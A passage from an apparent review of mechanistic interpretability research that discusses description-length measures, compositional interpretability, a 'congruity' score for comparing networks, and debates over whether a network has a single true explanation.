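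A measure can also leave out ideas that an explanation relies on. The example counts bits for each pair of gates but not for the idea of pairing them. There are 5,040 ways to match seven gates with seven others, so stating the right one could take another 12 bits. The explanation would still be much shorter than the alternatives at 35 bits, but when two explanations differ by only a few bits, omissions like this could determine which one is shorter.

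### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis and colleagues apply description length to the parts of a network as well as the whole. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, together with the function that each box computes. We can explain a box by its place in the diagram or by its function, and their *consistency condition* requires the two explanations to be the same. If ⟦f⟧ is the function that box f computes, then

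explanation of f = explanation of ⟦f⟧.

Two boxes that compute the same function must therefore get the same explanation, wherever they are. This rules out labels that nobody has checked against what the boxes do, but we could still explain every box as "a mathematical function". So Gauderis and colleagues also require that we can reconstruct each box's function from its explanation, with an error of at most ε.

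In the XOR network, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we call it "OR", we reconstruct 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the explanation fails for any ε below 1, but if we call it "the number of inputs that are on", the reconstruction is exact. Replacing h₁ with an exact OR also changes the network's output on (1, 1) from 0 to −1. In a deeper network, large weights in later layers could magnify this kind of error.

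Statisticians usually add the two terms of the description length because their data contain noise. We know exactly what a network computes, so Gauderis and colleagues prefer to limit the error and look for the shortest description within that limit. *Compressive refinement* is their term for redrawing the diagram so that it computes the same function but takes fewer bits to describe. Their example is a network that classifies an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire.

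| Version | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 256 | 3 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes for animal and colour, but the colour box also reads a value computed for the animal | 208 | 10 | 1,824 bits |
| The colour box reads only its own inputs | 200 | 9 | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes eight weights and a wire, which leaves the function unchanged only if the colour box's output didn't depend on them. Removing them would shorten the description however many bits we assigned to each weight and wire. Whether the result is shorter than the single-box description depends on how many bits we assign. If we assigned more than about 75 bits to each box or wire, the single-box description would be the shortest of the three.

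A description that takes fewer bits can still be a worse explanation, because people may find the new parts harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also count the bits needed to relate the parts' functions to human concepts. Under their *parsimony criterion*, a refinement gives a more concise explanation exactly when it saves at least as many bits on the representation as it adds to this second count. For example, a refinement that saves 80 bits on the representation fails the criterion if the new parts take 100 more bits to explain.

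Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always meets this criterion if the code never gives a shorter representation to a version that is harder to interpret. But to check a code, we would already need to know which versions are easier to interpret, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the measure. They suggest codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical versions, which is a sensible guess, but acknowledge that the code in their example doesn't meet the condition. Even with a suitable code, the guarantee covers only an upper limit on the length of the explanation, and the shortest possible explanation may not change. They haven't yet tested the framework on trained networks.

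The framework clarifies a trade-off between existing methods. Ordinary transcoders have to match each layer separately, so they can't capture a mechanism that spans several layers. Methods that only have to match the network's final output can capture such a mechanism, but their parts may not correspond to anything in the original network. This freedom may also make the parts less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders varied much more with the random seed when they were trained to match the final output.

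### Comparing networks without explaining them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks have the same explanation without knowing what that explanation is. If the test works, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list all these networks, so they make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. They then measure how well a linear function can predict one variant's activations from another's, in both directions. If the two networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be no more alike than variants of different networks.

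Their score, *congruity*, can be written as

1 − |a + b − 1|,

where a is the share of trials in which a variant of the first network is at least as close to another variant of the first as to a variant of the second, and b is the same share starting from the second network. If the variants are indistinguishable, a and b are both about ½ and the score is 1. If variants are always closest to others of their own network, a and b are both 1 and the score is 0.

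Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six algorithms into transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

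The next test used indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for this task and Pythia models of all sizes use another. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. We would expect this if congruity detects shared algorithms. But models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, which alone could make their activations similar. A harder test would use models from one family that solve the same task in different ways, such as the clock and pizza networks for modular addition.

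A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. The congruity was 0.48 across all words and higher for sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets, which depend heavily on grammar. The difference is plausible, but 0.48 is hard to interpret on its own because different sorting algorithms had about the same average.

Sun and Toneva say that the level at which the test compares interpretations depends entirely on the changes used to make the variants. If we allowed any change that preserved the outputs, all networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent. Allowing every possible alignment map has the same effect, because then any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. A researcher who wanted two networks to match could therefore choose more drastic changes.

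The formula makes this easier by averaging the two directions. Suppose any two variants of the first network are 1 unit apart, any two variants of the second are 10 units apart, and any variant of the first is 5 units from any variant of the second. Then a is 1 and b is 0, so the congruity is 1, a perfect match, even though the first network's variants are clearly separate from the second's. Reporting a and b separately would reveal the problem.

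Sun and Toneva also prove limits on what similar activations can tell us. Let D be the distance between the two networks' representations, and E the distance between the two sets of networks that implement their interpretations. Under several assumptions,

(D − s)/(L + 1) ≤ E ≤ D + s + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here s covers differences in output and errors in predicting outputs from representations and representations from outputs, L limits how much a change to a circuit can change its representation, and ω measures how much the representations miss. Each κ is the greatest distance between two networks that implement the same interpretation. If D = 0.5, s = 0.1 and L = 3, E is at least 0.1, so the interpretations must differ. But if both κs are 2, the upper limit is at least 4, however similar the representations are. Very different activations can show that two interpretations differ, but similar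 activations are good evidence of a shared interpretation only if that interpretation is specific enough that the networks implementing it vary little.

### What a good score is evidence of

Even if a description did well on all these measures, researchers would still disagree about what it showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that generalizes to new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the *ur-explanation*, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They adapt the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science. Relativity correctly predicts so many new results that it would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least approximately true. They argue that, similarly, networks could hardly succeed on new data unless their internal representations corresponded to something in the world.

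They then apply the argument again to the researcher's explanation. If it predicts the network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them, it is probably close to the ur-explanation. This step is less convincing because an explanation can also pass these tests by being flexible. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm with models that had random weights and so can't have contained it. The argument is stronger for explanations with few free parameters, which surprise accounting favors.

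Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument mainly supports the claim that there is an explanation to find. Two explanations would cast doubt on uniqueness if they predicted the results of every available intervention equally well and neither was a translation of the other. Méloux and colleagues' small networks are a partial example, although many of their rival explanations differed only in how they divided up a graded quantity. It is harder to say what would show that a network has no ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpretability would be in serious trouble if models relied mostly on concepts people can't understand, and they don't argue that this won't happen. But such a model could still contain an explanation, even if nobody could read it.

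Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several, which researchers often see as a problem, the split is a problem only if there is a single correct list of features. Williams and colleagues argue that networks, like organisms, have no single true level of description, and they would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a particular context.

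This fits the example of rules A and B, where the better choice depended on how many errors we could accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also agree that the best explanation depends on a person's goals and existing concepts. They differ from Williams and colleagues mainly on whether there is a single underlying structure. But the comparison with biology doesn't explain why two autoencoders of the same size find different features when only the random seed changes. Neither set of features is at a lower level than the other, and researchers would use both for the same purpose.

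If one decomposition worked best for steering a model, predicting its mistakes and detecting deception, that would be strong evidence against Williams and colleagues' view. Finding no such decomposition would be less informative, because defenders of a decomposition that fails one test can always say that it suits another purpose. To make the view testable, researchers would have to state the purpose and the measure of success before comparing decompositions.

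Hu and colleagues take a more experimental approach, starting with a provisional unit, testing it against evidence from neighbouring levels, and reconsidering it once they know which parts of the mechanism stay the same. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding those that were individually selective for it. Looking only for selective neurons would have missed that information. If the components of a circuit change between models but the algorithm doesn't, the algorithm is probably the better unit. Similarly, in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the lists of connections varied from run to run but the roles of the attention heads stayed much the same.

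The vaguest descriptions are often the most stable. "This network adds numbers" is true of every network that adds, whatever its algorithm. A stable unit therefore also has to predict what happens when we intervene on the network. A unit can be real even if it doesn't recur, since Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders usually missed some of the directions that had generated their artificial data.

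It would count against the approach if units that varied from run to run predicted interventions better than stable ones did. The evidence from GPT-2 so far favours the stable ones, since removing them damaged the model's predictions much more. But this experiment measured only how much the features matter to those predictions, and a feature can matter a great deal even if researchers are wrong about what it does.
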